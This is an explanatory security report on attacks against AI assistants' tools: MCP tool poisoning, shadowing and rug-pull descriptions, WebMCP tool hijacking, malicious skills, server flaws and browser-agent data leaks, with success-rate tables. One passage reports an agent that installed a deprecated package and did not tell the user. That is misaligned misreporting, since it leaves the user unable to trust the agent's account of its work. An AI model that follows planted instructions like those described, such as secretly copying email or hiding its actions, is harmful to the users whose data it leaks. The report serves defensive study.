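OWASP dropped the plugin category from its 2025 list. Pillar Security's *Strengthening LLM Security* notes that parts of it moved to "Excessive Agency", an entry about systems with more power than their task needs. The entry's 2023 text gave the example of a plugin for summarising email that could also send it. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* keeps the example but refers to "extensions", a term that also covers tools and skills. It traces the danger to excessive functionality, permissions or autonomy. In the email case, the remedies are to use an extension that can only read email, to give it a read-only login, or to have the user approve each message before it is sent.

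This change shifted attention from how well a plugin checks its input to how much it can do. The LangChain flaws fit the new entry less well. They now belong mostly under "Improper Output Handling", which covers applications that pass on a model's output without checking it enough.

A separate list for agents followed in December 2025. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) introduces the list, which has one entry for the misuse of legitimate tools and another for supply chains. The supply-chain entry includes compromised plugins, according to TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List*. Separating the two is useful because a developer can limit the permissions of a sound tool but has to remove a compromised one.

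Excessive Agency rose to third place in the 2026 list for language-model applications. Earlier rankings relied on practitioners' judgement, but OWASP (2026) tested that judgement against thousands of real incidents. The new ranking is therefore better supported, although it does not show how often such failures occur.

### From plugins to GPT Actions and MCP

OpenAI stopped new plugin conversations on 19 March 2024 and ended existing ones on 9 April. It replaced plugins with GPTs, custom versions of ChatGPT that could call outside services through "Actions". Techopedia's *The End of ChatGPT Plugins* quotes OpenAI as saying that GPTs had "full feature parity" with plugins. Actions also kept a similar structure, as Iqbal and colleagues note, so closing the plugin store did not remove the exposure that came with it.

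According to *What Happened to ChatGPT Plugins?* (Timms, 2026), OpenAI adopted MCP in 2025 and brought back the word "plugin" in July 2026, when it renamed its app directory. A plugin is now a package that can contain skills, a connection to a tool server and a visual interface. Timms, whose company sells one of the new plugins, adds that ChatGPT can now ask for permission before it acts, although users can turn these requests off.

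The rules for this directory address most of the problems the researchers found in 2023. OpenAI's current developer documentation, *Plugins*, forbids copycat designs, requests for passwords or full conversation histories, and descriptions that push the model to prefer one plugin over another. Developers must also verify their identity and label every tool that changes or sends data.

Rules of this kind work only if they are enforced. In 2023 OpenAI already prohibited plugins from placing instructions for ChatGPT in their responses, yet Iqbal and colleagues found a plugin in the store whose responses had a field named "instructions". The directory's rules also do not cover every connection. Timms reports that in the developer mode OpenAI offers to business and education customers, a user can attach any tool server by entering its web address. Because MCP is a shared standard, the same server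 can connect to Claude as well as ChatGPT, so a hostile server is no longer limited to the users of one chatbot.

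## How can a tool's description turn an assistant against its user?

A model reads a tool server's descriptions before it does anything for the user, as models did with the 2023 plugins (see "What did the first chatbot plugins expose?"). Those plugins all passed through OpenAI's store, but anyone can publish a tool server, and the server can change its descriptions at any time.

### How MCP works

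MCP involves three pieces of software. The host is the application the user sees, such as the Claude desktop app or the code editor Cursor. The client is the part of the host that manages the connection to a server. The server provides tools and may run on the user's computer or elsewhere. According to Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2025), one host can run several clients, so an assistant can use tools from several servers at once.

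Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a page of the specification, uses a weather tool as its example:

1. The client asks the server for a list of its tools.
2. For each tool, the server returns a name, a description and a schema, which lists the inputs that the tool accepts. It may add annotations, such as a hint that the tool only reads data.
3. The host places all this in the context, usually next to the developer's standing instructions.
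4. The user asks about the weather in New York, and the model outputs a call to the weather tool with "New York" as the input.
5. The host may ask the user to approve the call. The client then sends it to the server.
6. The server runs the function and returns the result, 72°F and partly cloudy. The client passes this to the model, which answers the user.

If the tools change later, the server can notify the client, which fetches the list again.

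By the end of step 3, the context holds the descriptions from every connected server, and the protocol does not prevent a description from referring to other tools. A host can't simply train its model to ignore instructions in descriptions, because legitimate descriptions contain them too. For example, the specification advises the developer of a shopping tool to state in the description how long a basket lasts, so that the model can take this into account.

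### Poisoning, shadowing and the changed description

In April 2025, Invariant Labs, a company that develops security products for agents, demonstrated how a hostile server could exploit an assistant by placing hostile instructions in a tool's description. Its *MCP Security Notification* (2025) describes this attack as tool poisoning.

The researchers connected Cursor to a calculator tool that accepted two numbers to add and a third input, a note. The tool's description contained instructions to read two private files first and put their contents in the note. One file held the settings for the user's tool servers, often including passwords or keys, and the other was a private key for logging in to other computers. The description also included a pretext for these steps and an instruction not to mention them. Cursor's agent already had access to both files, so the calculator did not need it.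 When the user asked for a sum, the agent read the files and sent their contents to the attacker's server along with the numbers.

In a second demonstration, the researchers connected Cursor to a trusted server that sent email and a hostile one that offered a calculator. The calculator's description included a false rule that the email tool had to send all messages to a particular address. Cursor's agent then sent the user's emails there, even when the user had named a different recipient. It did not have to call the calculator for the attack to work. Invariant Labs calls this shadowing. Sandboxing the hostile server's code would not prevent it, because the attack works through the description and does not depend on running that code during the task.

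In the third attack, which Invariant Labs calls a rug pull, a server can present a harmless tool description when the user approves it and replace it afterwards. Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025) combined this with shadowing. The user's agent had access to WhatsApp through a trusted server and to a "fact of the day" tool through a hostile one. The first time the hostile server ran, the tool's description was a single innocent sentence. From the second time on, it contained instructions to replace the recipient of any outgoing WhatsApp message with the attacker's number and to add the user's earlier chats to the text. The agent complied and sent the chat history as an ordinary WhatsApp message. WhatsApp's encryption did not prevent this because the agent could already read the chats.

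Two days later Invariant Labs added a version of the attack that needed no hostile server. The attacker sent the user a WhatsApp message containing planted text, which the agent read when it listed recent chats. This also worked, exposing the user's contacts, but it was slightly harder because the researchers had to make the text look like part of the tool's reply. They suggest that models may give less weight to a tool's results than to its description, which would make descriptions a particularly good place for hostile text. Later researchers tested 45 real servers and found that injection methods designed for tool results mostly failed when moved into descriptions, so attackers need to tailor the text to where it will appear.

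### Why the user's approval did not help

Cursor and the Claude desktop app both asked for confirmation before each tool call, and the attacks succeeded anyway. Users had a chance to notice something wrong when they connected the server and again when they approved a call.

When they connected the server, many users saw only a simplified version of the description. Users who read the full text could still be deceived by a later change, because the applications did not report changes to descriptions they had already shown.

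The confirmation for each call also hid the stolen data. In the calculator case, Cursor displayed the tool's name and some of the inputs, but even the expanded view left out the stolen key. In the WhatsApp case, the window showed an unfamiliar phone number and what looked like a one-word greeting. The chat history came after a long run of spaces, out of sight to the right, and the window had no visible scrollbar.

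A better window would have made both thefts easier to spot. Shadowing would still be hard to catch, because the user is asked to approve an action they have just requested, using a tool they trust. Someone who has told an assistant to send a message expects to be asked whether to send it, and would have to check every detail of that routine request to notice the attack.

Invariant Labs recommends that hosts show users the full descriptions and "pin" them by storing a digital fingerprint of each approved description and checking the current one against it. Pinning would stop the WhatsApp attack, but not the calculator attack, in which the description was hostile from the start. The official specification now recommends, but does not require, that hosts show users a tool's inputs before sending them and always let a person refuse a call. Its page on tools also does not require hosts to ask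 for approval again when a description changes.

### How often poisoned descriptions work

Invariant Labs reported no success rates. The 45-server study, *MCPTox* (2025), is a test set with 353 real tools and 1,497 malicious test cases. *MCP-ITP* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used 548 of these cases to measure a form of shadowing. The user's request calls for one tool on a legitimate server, and the poisoned description is meant to make the agent call a more powerful tool on the same server. For example, a user might ask to read a file, and the agent might instead overwrite a private key. The attack counts as successful if the agent calls the more powerful tool.

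Li and colleagues compared the handwritten descriptions in *MCPTox* with ones that a language model wrote and revised in response to test results. They tested nine models, three of them both with and without reasoning, and ran each test once.

| Model | Handwritten description | Automated description |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 48.2% | 84.2% |
| o1-mini | 59.5% | 82.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 44.8% | 78.4% |
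| GPT-4o-mini | 54.0% | 72.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 66.0% | 66.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.0% | 47.6% |
| Qwen3-32b, reasoning on | 45.1% | 69.9% |
| Qwen3-32b, reasoning off | 9.5% | 28.8% |
| Qwen3-235b, reasoning on | 32.5% | 45.3% |
| Qwen3-235b, reasoning off | 8.0% | 16.5% |
| Qwen3-8b, reasoning on | 20.3% | 40.5% |
| Qwen3-8b, reasoning off | 4.3% | 7.4% |

Automation raised the rate in every row, and by more than ten percentage points in eight of the twelve. It also made the descriptions harder to detect. With o1-mini as the detecting model, one scanner flagged 17.2% of the handwritten descriptions but only 1.0% of the automated ones. For a second scanner, the figures were 77.4% and 31.4%. A scanner that does well on known examples may therefore miss descriptions written to get past it.

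Li and colleagues conclude that more capable models are more vulnerable and that reasoning makes them more so, but the evidence is mixed. Qwen3-235b, the largest Qwen model tested, had lower attack success rates than Qwen3-32b. The success rate also excludes cases in which the agent called the poisoned tool itself, which would give the attacker whatever the agent put in the call. With reasoning off, Qwen3-235b did this in 53.7% of the automated cases and chose the correct tool in only 29.8%. With reasoning on, it chose the correct tool in 51.5%. Reasoning therefore raised the measured attack success rate for this model but also led it to behave correctly more often, while the two smaller Qwen models behaved correctly less often with reasoning on.

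### When a web page offers the tools

WebMCP is a newer protocol that lets a website offer tools directly to an agent in the browser. An online shop might offer tools for viewing the basket, applying a discount code and paying, so the agent would not have to navigate the page. The list of tools can change while the agent is working.

Many pages also run scripts from other companies, such as advertising networks. In *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning*, Lee, Chang and colleagues (2026) examined what a hostile script could do. They tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on four tasks: saving an article, emailing a sales report, paying for a purchase and updating a graphics driver. An attack succeeded if the agent called the hostile tool and data from the task reached the attacker.

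| What the hostile script did | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | User's task completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registered a tool under the real tool's name first | 100% | 100% | 100% | 17% |
| Removed the real tool and took over its name | 100% | 100% | 82% | 18% |
| Added a tool whose description presented it as a required step | 78% | 38% | 62% | 81% |
| Hid a similar instruction in a 1,203-word description | 35% | 0% | 72% | 85% |

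The first two rows are little evidence of the models' judgement, because the only tool the agent saw with the expected name was the attacker's. These attacks usually disrupted the task, although Lee and colleagues note that a more careful attacker could return convincing results and let the task continue. The last two rows are better evidence, since the real tools were still available. The attacks in those rows are also more worrying for users, who would usually see their task completed as normal.

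Newer models were not consistently harder to attack. The success rate of the "required step" attack rose from 72% on GPT-4o to 78% on GPT-5.4, but fell from 75% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 38% on Claude Opus 4.6.

The results also depended heavily on how the researchers set up the attack. In a supplementary test on a single task, marking the hostile tool as read-only was enough for the attack to succeed 87% of the time on average. In a broader test over four tasks, with a different tool name, the attack succeeded only 6% of the time with a read-only label. The label can therefore mislead a model, but the 87% rate doesn't establish how often it would do so in practice.

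Two simple defences cut the success rate of all four attacks to 0%. One rejected any tool that reused an existing name but came from a different source. The other limited the data that a third party's tool could receive. With both in place, agents still called the attacker's tool in most attempts, but no data got out. Theft can therefore sometimes be prevented even when the model doesn't recognise the deception.

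The experiment used a software substitute for WebMCP instead of Chrome's built-in version and simulated the defences outside the browser, so results in a real browser may differ. The attacker already has a hostile script on the page, which can read and alter much of that page without the agent. Through the agent, the attacker can also reach information from elsewhere, such as earlier steps of the task.

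None of these measurements covers a model released after June 2026, and most of the models in *MCP-ITP* were already old when it appeared. The measured success rates may therefore not apply to the leading models at the end of 2026.

### What the protocol's revisions fixed

Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) calls the 28 July 2026 version the protocol's fifth release. Much of the release's security work concerns authorization, the process by which a client gets permission to use a server on a user's behalf. After the user logs in, an authorization server issues an access token, a string that the client sends with every request. Anyone who steals the token can use it until it expires.

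In June 2025, Model Context Protocol (2025) already required clients to name the particular server for which they wanted a token. The 2026 revision adds protection against "mix-up" attacks, in which an attacker controls one of several authorization servers that a client uses and tries to make the client send it a login code from an honest server. A client must now record which authorization server it is dealing with and, if the reply names its sender, check that the two match. It must also keep credentials from different authorization servers separate. *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) describes these changes as clearer applications of established login practice, not a new security model.

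These rules apply only to servers that use authorization, which is optional according to Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026). A remote server that supports authorization should follow the rules, while a server that communicates through the computer's standard input and output should take its credentials from its local environment. *The New MCP Specification*, an analysis by Zavodchik, Fogel and Meiri for the security company Akamai, nevertheless says that the update forces a move to strict login standards.

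Better authorization would not have stopped Invariant Labs' attacks. The calculator's description came from the calculator's real server, which the user had chosen to connect. A perfect identity check would have confirmed that the server was real, and a secure connection would have delivered the hostile text intact. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) covers dangers such as stolen tokens, intercepted login codes and false redirects, but none of its rules addresses how a tool's text affects a model.

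Knowing who runs a server still helps prevent an impostor from posing as a bank's server, and it lets a company restrict its staff to publishers it has checked. But a checked publisher can turn hostile or be hacked. Authorization can also limit the damage by granting read-only access, but that would not have protected the WhatsApp user, who wanted the agent to send messages and had given it permission to do so.

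gkanellopoulos, in *Tool Metadata Poisoning*, quotes the November 2025 specification as conceding that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level". The 2026 specification does require clients to treat a tool's annotations as untrusted unless the server is trusted. A host can follow this rule by ignoring a read-only hint when it decides whether to ask for approval. If the hint also appears in the context, however, it may still influence the model, as it sometimes did in the WebMCP tests.

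### What the 2026 revision removed

Before July 2026, a Model Context Protocol client and server began with a handshake, and the server could assign a session identifier that the client attached to each later request. Anyone who stole this identifier could impersonate the client. The protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists both the handshake and the session as removed. Each request now carries the information needed to process it, so any copy of a server can answer it. The change was mainly meant to make large services easier to run, but it also eliminates this form of session theft.

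Servers can also no longer send requests to the client at arbitrary times. If a tool needs more information during a call, the server replies that it needs input, and the client repeats the call with the answer.

Three features are being phased out. Roots lets a host tell a server which folders to work in, Sampling lets a server ask the host's model to generate text, and Logging sends the server's records to the client. According to the official announcement by Model Context Protocol (2026), all three will keep working for at least twelve months, although new software should not adopt them. Writing for the security company Backslash two months before the release, Pik (2026) overstates the change in *New MCP Spec Opens Three New Attack Surfaces. Security, Get Ready*, warning that Roots "no longer exists" and that agents will lose the limits it set on their access to files. The longer-term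 concern is reasonable, because each developer will have to limit access to files in some other way once Roots is removed.

### State that passes through the model

With sessions removed, tools that have to remember something between calls need another way to do it. The specification uses a handle, a short string that identifies a stored item. A shopping server might create a basket and return its handle, which the model then includes each time it adds a product. Unlike the old session identifier, which travelled outside the context where the model could not see it, a handle is part of the context, so planted text can influence what the model does with it.

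Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, argues that text planted in a work ticket or a tool's reply could leak a valid handle to an attacker. Pik adds that handles could end up in shared transcripts and chat messages. A hostile reply could also supply the attacker's own handle, so that the model puts the user's data into an item that the attacker controls.

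Kale's title holds only for servers that accept a handle without checking who sent it. For servers with a login, the specification calls a handle "a name, not a capability". Unlike one of Hardy's capabilities, it carries no permission of its own. The server should check the caller's permission on every call, which makes a stolen handle useless to anyone who lacks that permission. A server without a login cannot make this check, so anyone who has the handle can use it. The specification advises such servers to make handles hard to guess and let them expire. All of this is guidance, so users depend on each developer to follow it.

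A related risk arises when a server pauses a task and gives the task's state to the client. For example, if a payment is waiting for approval, the client may hold the details and return them when the task resumes. Someone who controls the client could change the amount or recipient in the meantime. Zavodchik and colleagues note that the specification includes a warning for developers to verify that returned state is unaltered, but does not prescribe a method.

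### Interfaces supplied by servers

MCP Apps, an official extension, lets a server send an interactive panel, such as a form or a chart, for the host to display. The host must run it in a sandboxed frame. Tools declare their panel templates in advance so that hosts can review them before anything runs, according to the announcement of the release candidate (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

The sandbox restricts what the code can reach, but it cannot stop a panel from deceiving the user. Pik gives the example of a panel that imitates a code editor's login window. A programmer who types a password into it gives that password to the server. This resembles web phishing, except that the fake window appears inside a program the programmer already trusts.

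An honest server's panel can also be dangerous. Zavodchik and colleagues describe an attacker who uses a tool to store a hostile script as ordinary content, such as a comment. When another user opens a panel that displays the comment, the script may run and copy any private data the panel shows. Reviewing the template in advance might not catch the script, because the comment is added later. Web developers have long dealt with this attack by converting stored text into a form that the browser displays but does not run, and developers of MCP Apps will have to do the same.

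Akamai and Backslash base these warnings on reading the specification, and both sell protection against the threats they describe. Neither reports an actual attack through a handle or a panel. SecurityWeek adds that the exposure is growing in the servers developers build with the new features, not in the protocol itself.

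## What do tool servers and skills add as ordinary software?

A tool server is a program, and many skills contain programs too. These programs can have the same flaws as any other software, and their suppliers may be careless or dishonest. An attacker can often exploit these weaknesses without influencing a model, whereas tool poisoning works by putting hostile text in front of one ("How can a tool's description turn an assistant against its user?").

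### Server-side request forgery

Many tools fetch something from a web address, such as a page of documentation or a data file. In server-side request forgery, an attacker chooses the address and the server makes the request. The server may be inside a company's network, where it can reach machines that are closed to outsiders. The attack has four steps:

1. A tool accepts a web address, or part of one, as an input.
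2. The attacker supplies the address of an internal machine. If the server accepts calls from anyone, the attacker can send this directly. Otherwise, planted text may lead an agent to send it.
3. The server does not check where the address leads and makes the request from inside the network.
4. The tool returns the reply, which may contain private data. On many cloud computers, one internal address supplies login credentials for the cloud account.

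*Otto Support*, from the security company Bishop Fox, treats this as a long-known web flaw in a new setting. It warns that one mishandled address can give an attacker initial access to a cloud account or control of a developer's laptop. The LangChain web-request plugin of 2023 had the same weakness.

An address can pass the check and still lead the server somewhere it shouldn't go. A permitted site can redirect the server to a forbidden one. In an attack called DNS rebinding, an attacker who owns a domain name can also point it at a harmless machine during the check and at an internal machine a moment later.

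*Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that five unrelated organisations had fixed this flaw in their tool servers by October 2026: Google, JPMorgan Chase, the database company Weaviate, the French government's digital directorate and the Indonesian city of Tangerang. Google's server, which connects agents to databases, did not restrict redirects or check the IP address behind a hostname. Google rated the flaw's severity 8.0 out of 10. JPMorgan's server had two tools that fetched documents, one only from approved sites and the other from any address it received.

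The independent researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin reported all five flaws and says five US federal tool servers still have unresolved ones. Mohiuddin had predicted in May that teams with no code in common would keep making this mistake. The five cases fit that prediction, but they come from one person looking for one flaw, so they don't show how common it is. The security company CloudSEK cites a broader figure from BlueRock Security, which found that 36.7% of more than 7,000 tool servers were vulnerable to request forgery.

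Mohiuddin has also proposed security guidance for MCP in *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems* (Syed, 2026). The MCP specification already had binding rules on access tokens, so the proposal goes too far in stating that the specification defines no binding security requirements. However, those rules don't make a server check the addresses it fetches.

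### Langflow's anonymous administrators

Langflow is an open-source program for building agents and automated workflows. It can offer these to other AI applications as tools through MCP. IBM handles reports of Langflow's security flaws. One of the flaws reported in 2026 was a login that gave full control to anyone who could reach the server.

IBM's *Unauthenticated Superuser Token Issuance via Auto-Login Endpoint* (2 July 2026) describes a flaw in Langflow's automatic login, which was on by default. Any caller on the network could use it to get an access token with superuser rights, valid for 365 days, without a password. Loose browser settings might also have let a hostile website steal such a token from a visitor.

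A second bulletin from the same day, IBM's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution via Auto-Login Bypass and Code Validation* (2026), shows how this led to control of the whole server. Langflow had a function that checked users' Python code, but it executed any function definitions in that code. Python runs some parts of a definition, such as default values, as soon as it reads them. An attacker could therefore obtain a token and submit a program that the check would run, which is remote code execution (running one's own program on someone else's machine).

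IBM recommended version 1.10.1 as the fix, but it did not fully fix the login flaw. On 28 October IBM disclosed two more flaws that attackers could exploit without an account, both rated 9.8 out of 10 for severity. The Hacker News' *Critical Langflow Flaws Could Let Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code on Servers* (2026) quotes IBM's bulletin as attributing one flaw to "an incomplete remediation of an auto-login security control". The other let attackers run code remotely through the MCP function that lists a server's tools.

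*MCP as the New Attack Surface* (Trent, 2026) describes a way to attack Langflow. Earlier fixes had shortened the life of a token, but Langflow still issued it to anonymous callers. With superuser rights, an attacker could list the tools for building workflows, create a workflow containing Python code and have Langflow run it.

Every release from 1.0.0 to 1.12.8 had both flaws. Version 1.13.0 fixed them and turned automatic login off by default. A note in Langflow's code had warned that automatic login was only for development. IBM's bulletin is unclear on whether servers with automatic login turned off were also vulnerable.

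A module for Metasploit, a public toolkit for testing attacks, already uses the login flaw to list a server's tools, though it does not run code. At the end of October, the US cybersecurity agency CISA had six earlier Langflow flaws in its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities, including the code-checking one from July, but neither of the new ones. *Hackers Start Exploiting Critical Langflow Vulnerability* (Arghire, 2026) had reported attacks in September through another flaw that let outsiders run Python code. According to Intruder's *CVE-2026-127067* (2026), a further flaw that affects version 1.13.0 itself became public on 3 December, although an attacker needs an account to use it.

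Other operators leave tool servers open to strangers. CloudSEK cites a survey by the company Knostic that found 1,862 tool servers exposed to the internet. Knostic checked 119 of them by hand, and all 119 showed their list of tools to callers who had not logged in. A complete survey is difficult because tool servers have no central register or standard port. *Exposed by Design* (2026) combined eleven sources, including software registries and internet scans, to find 640 live servers for security testing in July 2026.

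### Servers that nobody repairs

Developers often ask a coding agent to set up a connection without naming the software to use. Glow Labs, a security research group, examined records of real sessions and found agents installing tool servers that their maintainers had abandoned (Zorz, 2026, *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched*). In one session, a developer asked for a GitHub server. GitHub maintains one, but the agent chose an old example server from Anthropic that, according to its archived page, will get no more security updates.

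Glow Labs studied only sessions in which an agent installed or suggested an abandoned server. In 98% of them, the agent appears to have taken the server's name from its model's training data. In the other 2%, the user asked for the server by name. Because the study included only these sessions, the figures do not measure how often agents make this mistake.

The researchers found four serious flaws in the abandoned servers. The worst is in a server for Puppeteer, a program that controls a web browser. Planted text can lead an agent to have the server start any program on the computer instead of the browser. The developer's permission for web browsing also covers this call, so the agent's software allows it. The maintainers archived the server in May 2025 and do not plan to fix it.

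The abandoned packages have had more than 17.3 million downloads since July 2025, though one person or automated system can account for many of them. Glow Labs has seen no attacks that use the flaws. But the flaws are easy to overlook, because the agent can install a server without adding it to the project's list of required software, and scanners have no official identifiers to look up. Telling the agent to check first may not help. In one session, the agent checked, received a notice that the package was deprecated, installed it anyway and did not tell the user.

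### Malicious servers and skills

A supplier can also deliberately put malicious code in a tool server. CloudSEK describes postmark-mcp, exposed in September 2025, as the first confirmed malicious tool server in real use. It let AI assistants send email through the Postmark service and secretly copied the messages to an outside address.

*MCP-38* notes that registries accept tool servers without checking who is registering them, so an attacker can publish one under a name that suggests a well-known company. Nobody appears to have published a reliable count of malicious servers in these registries. Zhao and colleagues' figure of 27.2% is the share of servers offering legitimate tools that an attacker could misuse, not the share that are malicious.

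Researchers have counted malicious skills more carefully. A skill's instructions are in a file called SKILL.md. The agent reads a short description of the skill when a session starts, loads the full instructions when a request matches, and runs any scripts the instructions call for. Unlike a remote tool server, a skill normally runs on the user's computer with all the user's permissions.

In *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 98,380 skills from two public registries in January 2026. They searched the skills for suspicious patterns, using a language model to help with the written parts, and ran each of the 4,287 they flagged in an isolated environment that contained fake passwords. Two researchers then reviewed the 762 skills that did something suspicious and confirmed 157 as malicious. The registries later removed all 157.

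This total is a minimum because each run lasted at most 60 seconds. The researchers later examined 413 of the suspicious skills they had not confirmed and found that 93.2% had dormant triggers that had not gone off in that time. If one in ten of the skills with such triggers were hostile, the total would more than triple.

Other counts used different methods. *Context Matters* (2026) gives the share of skills that marketplaces' own scanners flagged as suspicious. *SKILLLITE* (2026) repeats Cisco's figure for ClawHavoc, a single campaign against the ClawHub marketplace. In *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) and *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026), people reviewed skills that an automatic detector had flagged.

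| Source | Date | Skills covered | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | January 2026 | 98,380 in two registries | Screening, test runs and manual review | 157 malicious (0.16%) |
| *Context Matters* | March 2026 | Three marketplaces | Marketplaces' own scans | 6% to 46.8% suspicious |
| *SKILLLITE*, citing Cisco | March 2026 | ClawHub | Count of one campaign | Over 800 malicious (about 20%) |
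| *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* | May 2026 | Older copy of ClawHub | Manual review of some flagged skills | 76 malicious |
| *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* | June 2026 | 134,934 in three marketplaces | Manual review of a sample of flagged skills | 82 with hidden malicious content |

The highest percentages are the least informative because, as *Context Matters* acknowledges, they could reflect either many malicious skills or many false alarms. Liu and colleagues confirmed only 3.7% of the skills their first screening flagged.

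The two ClawHub counts differ about tenfold, although both seem to describe a marketplace of around 4,000 skills. The reviewers who found 76 did not have time to check everything their detector had flagged, so 76 is also a minimum. Cisco's 20% quickly went out of date because ClawHub had grown to more than 64,000 skills by June, and 800 would be just over 1% of those.

### When the harm is in the instructions

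One of the skills that Liu and colleagues confirmed was for sending email. Its written instructions told the agent to add an outside address as a hidden recipient, and not to ask the user's permission or mention it. The effect is much like that of postmark-mcp, but here the code that sends the email can be harmless, so a scanner that looks for harmful code would find none.

Liu and colleagues found 632 flaws in the malicious skills, 84.2% of them in SKILL.md files and only 8.5% in scripts. The study classes only 209 of the 632 as instruction-level attacks, which work by persuasion, so at least 323 of the 532 flaws in SKILL.md files were of other types, such as commands that download and run a program.

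In *MalSkillBench*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) tested how well scanners cope with this mixture, using 3,944 malicious skills and 4,000 popular harmless ones. They took 703 of the malicious skills from ClawHub and generated 3,214 with a language model to cover attacks that are rare in marketplaces.

| Scanner | Malicious skills caught | Harmless skills flagged, out of 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal (antivirus engines) | 21.6% | 4 |
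| Snyk Agent Scan (fixed rules) | 28.7% | 82 |
| AI-Infra-Guard (language model) | 86.6% | 620 |
| Sentry Skill Scanner (rules and language model) | 98.4% | 937 |
| DataSentinel (prompt injection detector) | 99.7% | 3,979 |

VirusTotal caught 87.9% of the skills from ClawHub, most of which installed ordinary malware. Its overall score was much lower, which shows that it does little against other kinds of attack. DataSentinel flags nearly every skill, because harmless skills are also full of instructions to the agent.

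A scanner has to judge whether each instruction serves the skill's stated purpose, because installing a program or asking for a password may be normal in one skill and an attack in another. An attacker can also split the harm, so that the instructions tell the agent to prepare a file and a script then uses it, and neither part looks hostile alone. Scanners that use a language model to read the whole skill catch more harmful skills. Sentry's scanner caught 97.6% of the skills whose harm was entirely in the instructions, while a Cisco scanner with fixed rules caught 18.7%. But Sentry's also flagged almost a quarter of the harmless skills, so a marketplace using it would have many false alarms to review.

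### Is the model or the software around it the weak point?

Much of this evidence supports the view that the software is the weak point. Even if a model never followed planted text, an attacker could still take over a Langflow server by calling it directly, postmark-mcp would still copy every email, and any server that accepts calls from strangers would still be open to request forgery. These attacks would work just as well if an ordinary program made the tool calls.

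The harmful part of the email skill is a sentence that does nothing until a model reads it and acts on it. The same is true of tool poisoning. Patching cannot remove these attacks, because there may be no faulty code to patch.

Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, argues that threats to agents have no direct counterpart in traditional software security. One of Chu's examples is a tool server that steals data through instructions hidden in its descriptions. The argument holds for such attacks but not for those on Langflow. Chu's survey covers 116 papers and largely excludes suppliers' security bulletins, where many conventional flaws appear. Databases of software flaws favour conventional flaws, because they are designed to record faults in particular versions of a product.

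Many attacks need both kinds of weakness. Of the 703 skills that Guo and colleagues collected from ClawHub, 86.3% told the user or agent to install a fake prerequisite. The malware was conventional, but the agent could read the instruction and install it. Only 12 skills (1.7%) attacked the agent itself. One of these changed the agent's settings so that every later session would fetch and run the attacker's code. Liu and colleagues put 16 of their 157 skills (10.2%) in a similar category. Neither share reliably predicts future attacks, since two accounts published 81% of the first set and a single attacker was responsible for 54.1% of the second.

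For the abandoned Puppeteer server, fixing either weakness would be enough to prevent the attack. Developers could make the server reject requests to start arbitrary programs, or make the model ignore planted text. Fixing the server is more reliable because it can be made to reject such requests every time, whatever text the model receives.

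## What do agents that browse, write code and operate computers expose?

Installing a tool server is usually only one step in an agent's task. An agent may take hundreds of steps, choosing each based on the last result, and it often works in a user's browser or on a developer's computer.

### The agent's loop

Agents work by repeating a short cycle:

1. The surrounding software places an observation in the context, such as a web page, a file, the output of a command or a picture of the screen.
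2. The model chooses an action and outputs a request for it.
3. The software carries out the action, for example by clicking a button, editing a file or running a program.
4. The result becomes the next observation, and the cycle continues until the model finishes or something stops it.

Anything an agent observes is an entry point for attackers if a stranger can influence its content. A browsing agent observes web pages and search results, while a coding agent observes files, error messages and installation logs. An agent that operates a computer usually works from screenshots, so it observes anything on the screen, including advertisements and previews of incoming email.

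Agents often act with the user's permissions. A website treats an agent's click in a logged-in browser as the user's click, and the operating system runs an agent's command under the user's account. Computers generally let a program read its user's files on the assumption that the user chose to start it, but an agent may have started the program because of a sentence on a web page.

The loop also allows an attack to consist of many steps that each look harmless. In July 2026 Willison described such an attack on Claude's ordinary chat, which can open web pages and remembers facts about the user. To stop the model from writing private data into a web address, Anthropic let it open only addresses the user had typed, a search had returned or a page it had already fetched contained. The researcher Ayush Paul built a site that asked AI assistants to identify their user by following links, one for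 each letter of the alphabet. Claude spelled out the user's name link by link, and Paul also obtained the user's home city and employer. The site showed these pages only to Claude, so a person visiting the address would not have seen them. Anthropic has since stopped the tool from following links on pages it has fetched.

Every request in that attack visited an existing page. The order of the visits encoded the private data, so checking each action separately would not detect the leak.

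### How a browser agent joins websites that the browser keeps apart

When a user logs in to a mail site, the site gives the browser a cookie, a small token that the browser sends back with each later request to keep the user logged in. A rule called the same-origin policy normally prevents one site's scripts from reading another site's pages. A hostile page in one tab therefore can't read a mailbox open in another, even though the browser holds the cookie that gives access to it.

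The same-origin policy does not restrict the user, who can read one tab and type into another, and a browser agent has the same freedom. If text on a hostile page leads the agent to open the mailbox and copy a message into a form on the hostile site, the browser supplies the right cookie and the request looks like an ordinary visit to the mail site. The data moves between the sites through the model's context, so no script breaks the policy.

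Some of these agents are complete browsers, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas and Perplexity's Comet. Others, such as Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, are extensions to an existing browser. Claude for Chrome stays logged in, and ThaiCERT's *Chrome Extension “Claude” Poses Security Risks* (2026) relays a warning from the security company Zenity Labs that this gives Claude continuing access to services such as Google Drive and Slack under the user's identity.

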